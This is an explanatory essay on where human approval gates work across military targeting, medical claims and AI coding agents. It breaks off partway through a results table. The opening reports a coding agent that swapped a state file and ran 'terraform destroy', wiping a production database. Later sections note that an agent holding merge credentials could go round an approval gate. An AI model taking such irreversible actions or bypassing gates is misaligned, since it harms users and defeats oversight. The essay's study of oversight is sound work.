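# Where human approval adds oversight in a multi-stage decision: military targeting, clinical care and AI agents

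## Four stages of a decision and what a human approval can do at each

Human approval is a safeguard in which a process stops until a person says yes or no. Commanders approve air strikes, pharmacists approve prescriptions, and programmers approve the commands of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools. The stopping point is called an approval gate, and in some systems a program decides there instead of a person. Most consequential decisions pass through several stages before anything irreversible happens. A gate can be placed at any stage, but it is useful only if it prevents harm that would otherwise have occurred.

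### One task from request to result

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He described what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which records what already exists, and Grigorev's was still on his old computer.

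Before any of this, the agent had advised a separate setup for the new site, but he told it to use the infrastructure that already ran his online course platform. This saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month, but it mixed changes to the site with changes to the platform. Terraform can print a plan of its changes before making them. He let the agent produce and apply the plan, and didn't read it himself. Then he noticed a long list of new resources, which made no sense for a site that was joining an existing setup. Without the state file, Terraform had treated the account as empty. He cancelled the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

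Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched the Terraform archive, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That looked logical to him, and he did not stop it. The command deleted the database, the private network, the server cluster and the automatic backups, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He found out when he opened the platform and it was down. AWS staff found a snapshot that his console did not show and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

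A person could have checked the choice of a shared setup, the plan, the swap of the state file or the destroy command. Most people would put the approval at the destroy command, but the error was hard to see there because "terraform destroy" reads the same whether the state file lists a few duplicates or a whole business's infrastructure. By default, Terraform lists what it will delete and waits for a typed yes, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, an option that skips the wait. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The trouble began there, but the missing state file alone produced only duplicates, and the deletion targeted the real platform only after the file was restored. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a general distinction that applies here, between the point where a failure becomes visible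 and the point where the condition that enabled it entered.

### Selection, authorization, execution and review

During selection, a person or a program finds the options, ranks them or puts them into a plan. At authorization, a particular action gets permission just before it happens. During execution, the action is under way and someone can still interrupt it. Review comes after the action and is a check of the finished work or its effects.

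| Stage | Military strike | Medication order | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Target development: staff identify and nominate targets | Prescribing: a clinician chooses the drug and dose | Plan: the agent sets out its intended steps |
| Authorization | Strike approval | Pharmacist's check of the order | Permission prompt before a command |
| Execution | Engagement | Administration of the drug | Running the commands |
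| Review | Damage assessment | Monitoring of the patient | Review of the finished change |

In practice, the stages involve more steps than the table's rows show. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the US military's joint air tasking cycle, in which planners need 72 hours of lead time. After targets are nominated and before the order is written, planners match a munition to each target, which is called weaponeering, and allocate aircraft. Both steps belong to selection, so much is decided before anyone authorizes a strike. Software now does much of that selection work. *Beyond Targeting* reports that an Army corps with an AI decision-support system needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, who promised in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot,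 and added that AI tools could cut processes of hours or days to seconds. Most of that speed comes from selection, which his promise about authorization does not cover.

Developers who use coding agents do more at the selection stage than the word "plan" suggests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single large technology company, and sorted their oversight into four kinds of work: setting controls beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the output. The first two happen before the agent acts. Some developers listed things the agent must never delete, and others argued with it over a draft design until they were satisfied. Plan approval means approving the agent's intended course of work before it starts, rather than approving each step.

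Commercial products offer both sorts of control. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead. A software screen is an automated check like this one, which allows or blocks an action before it runs.

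Each stage is defined relative to an action. Programmers usually have an agent work on a separate copy of the code and merge the result into the main version, the protected branch, once they are happy with it. A person who reads the finished change is reviewing edits the agent has already made. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a proposal for building approvals into agent workflows, treats the merge as the irreversible action, and relative to the merge the same reading is an authorization. Much of the disagreement about whether people should approve "before" or "after" arises because writers have different actions in mind.

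### Degrees of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the standard account of how people and machines divide such work in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For example, a system might collect and sort data without human help but leave every decision to a person, or do the reverse.

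They used a ten-level scale for the decision stage. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

The four functions do not match the four stages exactly. Acquisition, analysis and most of the choosing happen during selection, and carrying out the action is execution. Authorization is more a setting on the decision scale than a separate function, and the model has no separate function for review. The model is useful here because it shows that "a human approves" fixes the level of automation for one function and leaves the other three open. Grigorev's agent worked out which resources were new, chose the method of deletion and ran the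 command. He kept a veto, which he exercised on information the agent had gathered. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation replaces some of what people do and changes the rest. An analyst who used to assemble a target file and now approves one has a different job, and may know less about the file.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for any arrangement in which a person takes part in a system's operation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several origins. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorizes consequential acts; and in machine learning, the human supplies training data. The phrase therefore does not specify what happens if the person does nothing, which is the practical difference between the main arrangements.

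When a person must approve each act, nothing happens until they respond, but every request takes time and attention. When a person watches and can interrupt, the action goes ahead unless they object, so the protection depends on them looking at the right moment and reacting quickly enough. Grigorev's first rescue was an interruption of this kind, made after the run had already created some resources. He was also supervising this way when he failed to stop the destroy command, which the agent announced and then ran when he did not object. When a person reviews the result afterwards, it stands unless they object, and objecting helps only as far as someone can undo the damage. Grigorev's review consisted of finding the site down, and it ended well because AWS held a copy he did not know about. He has since set up backups outside Terraform's control and a nightly test that they restore, which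 make any later review more useful.

Mixed arrangements are common. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agent systems, lists approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation. Under escalation, the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask a person. This saves human attention, but someone has to define the signals in advance, and a request that triggers none of them never reaches a person.

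### What an approver needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions for a person to do it effectively. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what to do about it. They also need the self-control to decide on that action and follow through, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

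For an approval gate these conditions become fairly concrete:

- **Power to stop the action.** A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Software has its own version: *Guarded Commits* notes that an agent holding the credentials for a merge can call the merge function directly and go round the gate.
- **Information that would reveal the error.** It has to be in front of the approver, or within reach, at the moment of decision.
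- **Time.** A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and in the extreme case too short to press the button.
- **Competence.** Sterz and colleagues leave it out of their definition because it works through the other conditions, but they doubt that an incompetent overseer could be effective. A physician who knows a disease well is better placed to see that a diagnosis is wrong.
- **Willingness to refuse.** An approver who must file a report after every refusal, or whose own work waits on the answer, has a reason to say yes.

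Grigorev had the power to stop the agent, since he had done so earlier that evening. He knew Terraform, nothing in his account suggests that he was short of time, and he had good reason to protect his own platform. But he did not know that the state file had changed.

European law covers part of this list. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. For certain biometric identifications, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Organizations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's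 *Article 26* page. Neither list includes time, unless "support" covers it. The duties on users of these systems are not yet in force. They start in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page.

### How an approval becomes empty

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite having such evidence. The AI Act uses the term for "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and Laux and Ruschemeier define it similarly in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Sterz and colleagues observe that it becomes more likely when the machine is usually right, because it is then reasonable to direct attention elsewhere.

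Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to rework a login module and gets dozens of prompts, one for each file, command and outside call. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the designer's dilemma that people click "approve" by reflex when there are too many prompts, but the agent can do irreversible damage when there are too few.

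Rubber-stamping is approval without an evaluation that could have led to a refusal. Bias, fatigue and an approval step that gives the approver nothing to evaluate can each cause it. Fewer prompts may help a tired approver, but they don't help one who sees only a command that looks the same whether it is safe or disastrous. Grigorev's lapse was closer to automation bias and had little to do with fatigue. He considered the agent's reason, found it sound and looked no further.

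### What would have happened otherwise

An approval should be judged by whether it prevents harm that would otherwise happen. Mitchell and colleagues write that the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight. Refusals alone do not show that an approval prevented harm either, because the refused request may have been harmless, or another safeguard might have stopped it anyway.

If Grigorev's agent had paused before the destroy command and shown him only the command to approve, he would very likely have clicked yes, because he had read the agent's reason and agreed with it. The approval would then have added nothing. A prompt that listed the production database among the resources to be deleted would probably have saved the database, since an odd list of resources had alarmed him earlier that evening. If he had already turned on AWS's deletion protection, as he did afterwards,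 the database would have survived a careless yes, and even a good approval step would have had less to add.

Quantifying the difference requires the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are bad, and the detection rate, which is the share of bad requests that the gate stops. The drawbacks to weigh against this are false rejections, which are refusals of acceptable requests, and the time people spend answering. The detection rate is hard to observe in ordinary use because a bad request that gets through may never be discovered. A tester can measure it with seeded errors, which are known bad requests with their effects disabled, by placing them among the real requests and checking whether the reviewer stops them.

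There are three main views on where human approval belongs. The first is that a person must authorize the final act, whatever machines have done before it. The second is that people should decide earlier, while the options and the plan are still open. The third is that software should screen individual actions while people supervise the whole process and step in when something looks wrong.

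## The view that a person must authorize the final act

In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula, who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, distinguishes between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". The kill chain is the military's term for finding and striking targets. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favors using AI to help select targets because his staff collected far more information than their analysts could process. Admiral Cooper's promise about final decisions fits this position. Officers who hold it can accept a great deal of automation in the earlier stages, as long as a person gives the final permission.

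*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes a longer argument from its author's own mistake. In August 2009, Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

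Ramos agrees that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He still wants a person to decide, because close combat depends on reading intent. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. He limits the claim to ground fighting and accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less to confuse them.

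### The case for the last gate

Authorization is the last point at which a refusal causes only a delay. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares weapons that attack on their own with software that only advises. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the error can lead directly to a lethal attack, whereas the same error by advisory software causes harm only if a person acts on it.

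Final authorization also covers more errors than an earlier approval, which cannot catch errors that enter later. Faulty intelligence, a wrong coordinate and an outdated list all have to pass through the final authorization before they hurt anyone. Grigorev's agent swapped the state file after he had told it to clean up the duplicates, so even a careful approval of the cleanup plan would have come too early.

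A person who approves late in the process can also judge the act itself rather than a forecast of it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether that approval extends to hunting down single tanks. If the swarm needed an operator's approval before each attack, the operator could check what was there at that moment. Some weapons already work this way. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

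Finally, a named person answers for the decision. Ramos could say within moments whose decision it was, which would be much harder if the fault lay somewhere among a sensor, a model and the staff who configured them.

These arguments establish that the final approver has an opportunity to stop every earlier error, but not that the approver can recognize one. Every input Ramos had pointed the same way, and he knew his men and their methods well. An officer approving a machine's recommendation may be in a worse position. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a person who relies on such output may be making legal judgments about a picture of events that they cannot check. In practice, the approver usually sees information about the act on a screen rather than the act itself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person can become a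 "passive approver" of what the system recommends.

Speed makes this worse. According to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which Task & Purpose confirmed, US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of one about every three minutes. Many people can approve strikes in parallel, so the average does not measure how long any one officer had, but it is fair to ask how much time each decision got.

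### What US military policy requires

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current debate concerns the second version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and see the system's status. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must break off or prompt the operator for more input.

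This requirement is weaker than the commanders' assurances suggest. Just Security notes that the standard does not require an operator to be in constant control, and that "appropriate levels" has no formal definition. The vagueness is deliberate because, as the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016, the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. The directive permits both semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets themselves once activated.

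For most autonomous weapons, the approvals that the directive explicitly requires come long before any strike. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defenses that protect ships and bases from incoming attacks. The directive is the text people most often cite for human authorization of the final act, but its firmest requirements apply to the choice of weapon. Just Security interprets US policy as not currently authorizing offensive, fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon has not directly said that it isn't deploying them.

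The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, so the 2023 wording may not last. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when they use AI, but its accountability clause does not mention strikes. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what safeguards would apply if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

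The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would put the standard into law by requiring systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly promoted that idea (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft is more specific than the directive, requiring that operators have a way to intervene or terminate an attack and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The same committee wants the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

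The House committee's version would instead extend the directive to mission planning because lawmakers worry about AI that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The requirement of human judgment would then also cover the earlier step of selecting targets.

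International rules remain unsettled. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that negotiators had removed from draft UN rules a requirement that a person check the target before a strike. UNN's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026) attributes the weakening to the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch goes much further than such a check, calling for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states can guarantee meaningful human control, which includes limiting the speed and number of decisions to what a person can think through.

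### What European and medical rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, but not military systems, which the Act exempts. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the powers to disregard, reverse and halt described earlier. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. But Article 14 has no general rule that a person must approve each output. Its closest requirement is that at least two people confirm biometric matches. A company could otherwise comply by having someone watch the system and intervene, if that were effective for the risk in question.

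These obligations were due to apply in August 2026 to the uses the Act lists and in August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's amendments postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as the duties on users. Until then, there will be no enforcement record to show what regulators count as effective oversight.

The clinician's role in a decision also affects whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device and so needs no FDA review before sale. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. In 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that makers describe the software's logic, data and known limits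 in plain language. It also took the position that software for time-critical decisions does not meet this condition, because the clinician has no time for the review.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It kept the independent-review test but relaxed its earlier position that programs should offer a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A clinician who once chose from a list may therefore face something closer to a yes-or-no decision.

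The test sets a higher standard than a signature because the clinician must be able to review the program's reasoning. But it applies to the software and its labeling, so a program can pass even if a busy clinician never reviews that reasoning. Much depends on the clinician's review, because the regulator does not itself check products that pass.

### The charge that a signature mostly moves blame

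Critics of human sign-off take their best-known phrase from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. She compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

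One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The misled operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them.

In a later case, the human operator was partly at fault but bore the criminal penalty for an accident with several causes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software could not properly classify a person crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber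 but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) extended this criticism from individuals to policy. Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He argued that requiring oversight also does harm. It makes a flawed or contentious algorithm look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to correct it, and it lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the algorithm to frontline staff.

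Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case. Green's argument raises a serious problem for the FDA's test, which treats a clinician's ability to review a recommendation as a reason not to regulate the software, without requiring evidence that clinicians catch its errors.

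*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica, describes a stark example of empty approval at a health insurer. Cigna's PxDx program compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay for a given test or procedure. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who signed off the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

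According to company records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost care and did not deny anyone treatment because the review took place afterwards, but a denial could still leave patients with the bill.

The harmful act here was wrongly denying a claim. A doctor had to authorize each denial because many states require a doctor's judgment before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. The doctors could stop any denial, but under their working arrangement they had neither the patient's record nor the time to use it, so the legal requirement added little more than a doctor's signature to each decision.

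### Whether law can demand more than a signature

Defenders of human authorization can answer that cases like Cigna's justify stricter rules. The EU has tried to write such rules. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. An organization could try to avoid this restriction by having a person click "accept", but EU data protection authorities rejected that approach in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a "token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

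The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank received a woman's score and refused her a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all applications for consumer credit. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the bureau would not have to explain the score and the bank would not know how it worked.

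SCHUFA shows that judges can look past a formal human decision to what determined the result. But it only partly supports the view that approval belongs at the final act, because the Court protected the borrower by treating the calculation of the score, at the selection stage, as the decision that mattered. The same reasoning, applied to a strike, would direct attention to the software that put the target on the list.

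A rule that requires substantive review also needs evidence, which someone can check, that the review took place. Since January 2025, California has required that a physician or other qualified professional make any denial of coverage based on medical necessity, and that AI tools take account of the patient's clinical circumstances. A regulator could expose a repeat of the Cigna pattern from timing records, since nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but slower rubber-stamping would be harder to prove. A bank clerk who follows the score 98% of the time may be deferring to it, or may have examined each case and found that the score is usually right. To find out which, an auditor would have to insert some wrong scores and see whether the clerk catches them.

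### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Requiring a named person to authorize the final act could reduce harm even if approvers catch few errors, provided that the prospect of answering for the result makes people more careful beforehand. An officer who expects questions may demand a better target file, and staff who know this may prepare one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of every 1,000 requests are bad and the approver stops 10% of them, preventing two harmful acts. If accountability also leads the people preparing requests to make a quarter fewer errors, only 15 bad requests arrive, the approver stops 1.5 of them on average, and 13.5 get through. Most of the improvement then comes from fewer errors in preparation, which a test of the approver's detection rate alone would miss.

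Some experimental evidence supports an effect of this sort. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of automation bias than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for other aspects, such as response time, did not have the same benefit. This matters for approval gates where managers track how quickly people clear the queue.

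Professionals responded differently in an earlier study by the same group. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no measurable difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This correlation doesn't show whether feeling accountable made pilots more careful or careful pilots were more likely to feel accountable. With only 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the instruction.

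In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychology research and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose opinion they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and concerned with how they reached the decision. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to give it that answer. Accountability is therefore unlikely to improve an approver's judgment when a superior plainly wants the strike or an employer plainly wants the denial.

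Medical malpractice law offers mixed evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for negligent care but their family members could. Their estimates suggest that immunity from suits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. By contrast, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, found that preventable safety problems in hospitals rose after five states capped malpractice damages. Most of the 37 studies that Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) showed no link between the threat of liability and the quality or outcomes of care.

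Malpractice insurance usually pays these claims, so the studies may understate what personal accountability would do. They also concern doctors who treat patients, who control far more of the outcome than someone who approves a finished recommendation. In Elish's cases, the person threatened with blame can do little about the error, while the designers who could prevent it are shielded. For accountability to work, consequences also have to be likely enough for people to expect them, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

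## The view that people should decide earlier, when options and plans are chosen

Some people want humans to decide at the selection stage, while the options are still open. Someone who approves only the final act can refuse it, but can't choose a better option that was dropped earlier or that nobody thought of. The doctors who signed Cigna's denials were in much the same position. They could refuse any of the denials, but they had no part in deciding which claims the program picked out.

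### The case for deciding early

Whoever chooses the options largely determines the outcome. Suppose a travel program searches 500 flights and asks a customer to approve one. The customer can compare that flight with staying at home, but not with the other 499. If the program offers five flights that differ in price and arrival time, the customer has a real choice, although the program has ruled out 495. Military staff have a similar influence over strikes through target development.

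An AI agent can ask for a user's approval and still leave them out of the choice. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but participants were frustrated when the agent picked among several valid options without consulting them. "AI should pause where I need to choose my objects," one of them said. Skipping the user's choice is also less safe because manipulative defaults and hidden terms are then more likely to go unnoticed.

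A second argument is that reviewing a plan makes better use of limited attention. An agent may take hundreds of actions under one plan, so a developer with 20 minutes for oversight can spend all of it on the plan or six seconds on each of 200 commands. A plan also shows the steps together, which helps reviewers notice harm that no single step would show.

Corrections usually take less work at this stage too. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed preferred to settle the design first because changing the code later was more work. Another found that redirecting an agent that had gone wrong midway did not correct it, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

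Early decisions can also limit how much damage a later mistake does, but people can make those decisions badly. Grigorev's agent recommended a separate setup that would probably have kept the course platform out of reach of the destroy command, and he overruled it.

### Whether people examine plans more closely

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company infers from this difference that users examine plans more closely, whereas they face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day and many approve them by reflex. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a software screen, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. Still, the gap is large, and it is what one would expect if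 users thought about plans but approved prompts without thinking.

A rejection rate does not show that anyone caught an error, however. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different software library, or because reading the plan made them realize that they wanted something else. The rejection rate combines two kinds of refusal:

rejection rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the base rate of bad requests, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of good requests that the person refuses. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans contain a serious error. Users who refuse 39 of the 100 may have refused all 10 bad plans and 29 good ones, a detection rate of 100%, or 39 good plans and no bad ones, a detection rate of zero.

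The 3% figure is just as ambiguous, because if one permission request in 100 is dangerous, a user who refuses three in 100 may be catching every dangerous one. Dangerous requests must outnumber refusals before a low rejection rate proves that any got through. For example, if 6% of requests were dangerous, a user who refused 3% would let through at least half of the dangerous ones.

The two percentages also measure different things, since one is a share of plans and the other a share of permission requests. On a day with two plans and 100 requests, users would reject an average of about 0.8 plans and three requests. They might therefore reject more requests than plans in total, although rejecting one plan could prevent many bad actions.

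The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that people also reject so many plans because rejecting a draft is a normal part of planning. Developers described going back and forth with the agent, asking, for example, why it wanted two classes (units of code) or why it had arranged the folders a certain way. When a response was somewhat better than the last, they became more specific and tried again. Someone who works like this has to form their own view of the design, which is much closer to choosing a plan than to ratifying one.

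Some went further and wrote part of the solution themselves. When the agent's plan kept missing the point, one developer wrote the central piece of code and gave it to the agent to build on. Others divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. One developer said this was necessary because an agent they had left to work alone would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere.

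All this takes effort, and the developers often did not know how much detail the agent needed. One gave the example of asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write that exact route into the code, whereas a good programmer would see that the program needs a setting for the length of the break. A developer approving an agent's plan has to anticipate gaps that an experienced colleague would fill without being told.

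### Whether early involvement prevents harm

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested early involvement more directly in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Computer-use agents operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. In the study, 48 people supervised such agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they engaged the person, and some were based on a plan.

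Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But when a problematic action did become visible, those strategies did not improve participants' success at intervening as much. Whether participants intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment needed their judgment, so having the controls was not enough. No strategy scored best on all of the participants' ratings.

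Preventing problematic actions can help a lot even if people get no better at correcting them. Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 tasks and its supervisor corrects 40% of them, leaving 12. If planning halves the problematic actions to 10 and the supervisor still corrects 40%, six remain. Without planning, the supervisor would have to correct 70% to get the same result. But the study had only 48 participants and four strategies, so it can give only a rough idea of how large such effects are.

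A larger experiment produced less favorable results. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) analyzed data from 248 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the initial plans were correct and three were flawed.

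They divided the participants into four groups. In the first, the agent planned and acted alone. In the second, people could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. In the third, they could not edit the plan but could approve, correct or replace each action. In the fourth, they could do both. The table gives the share of attempts that ended with a correct result for three of the tasks, and the average across all six.

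| Task | Agent alone | Person checks actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
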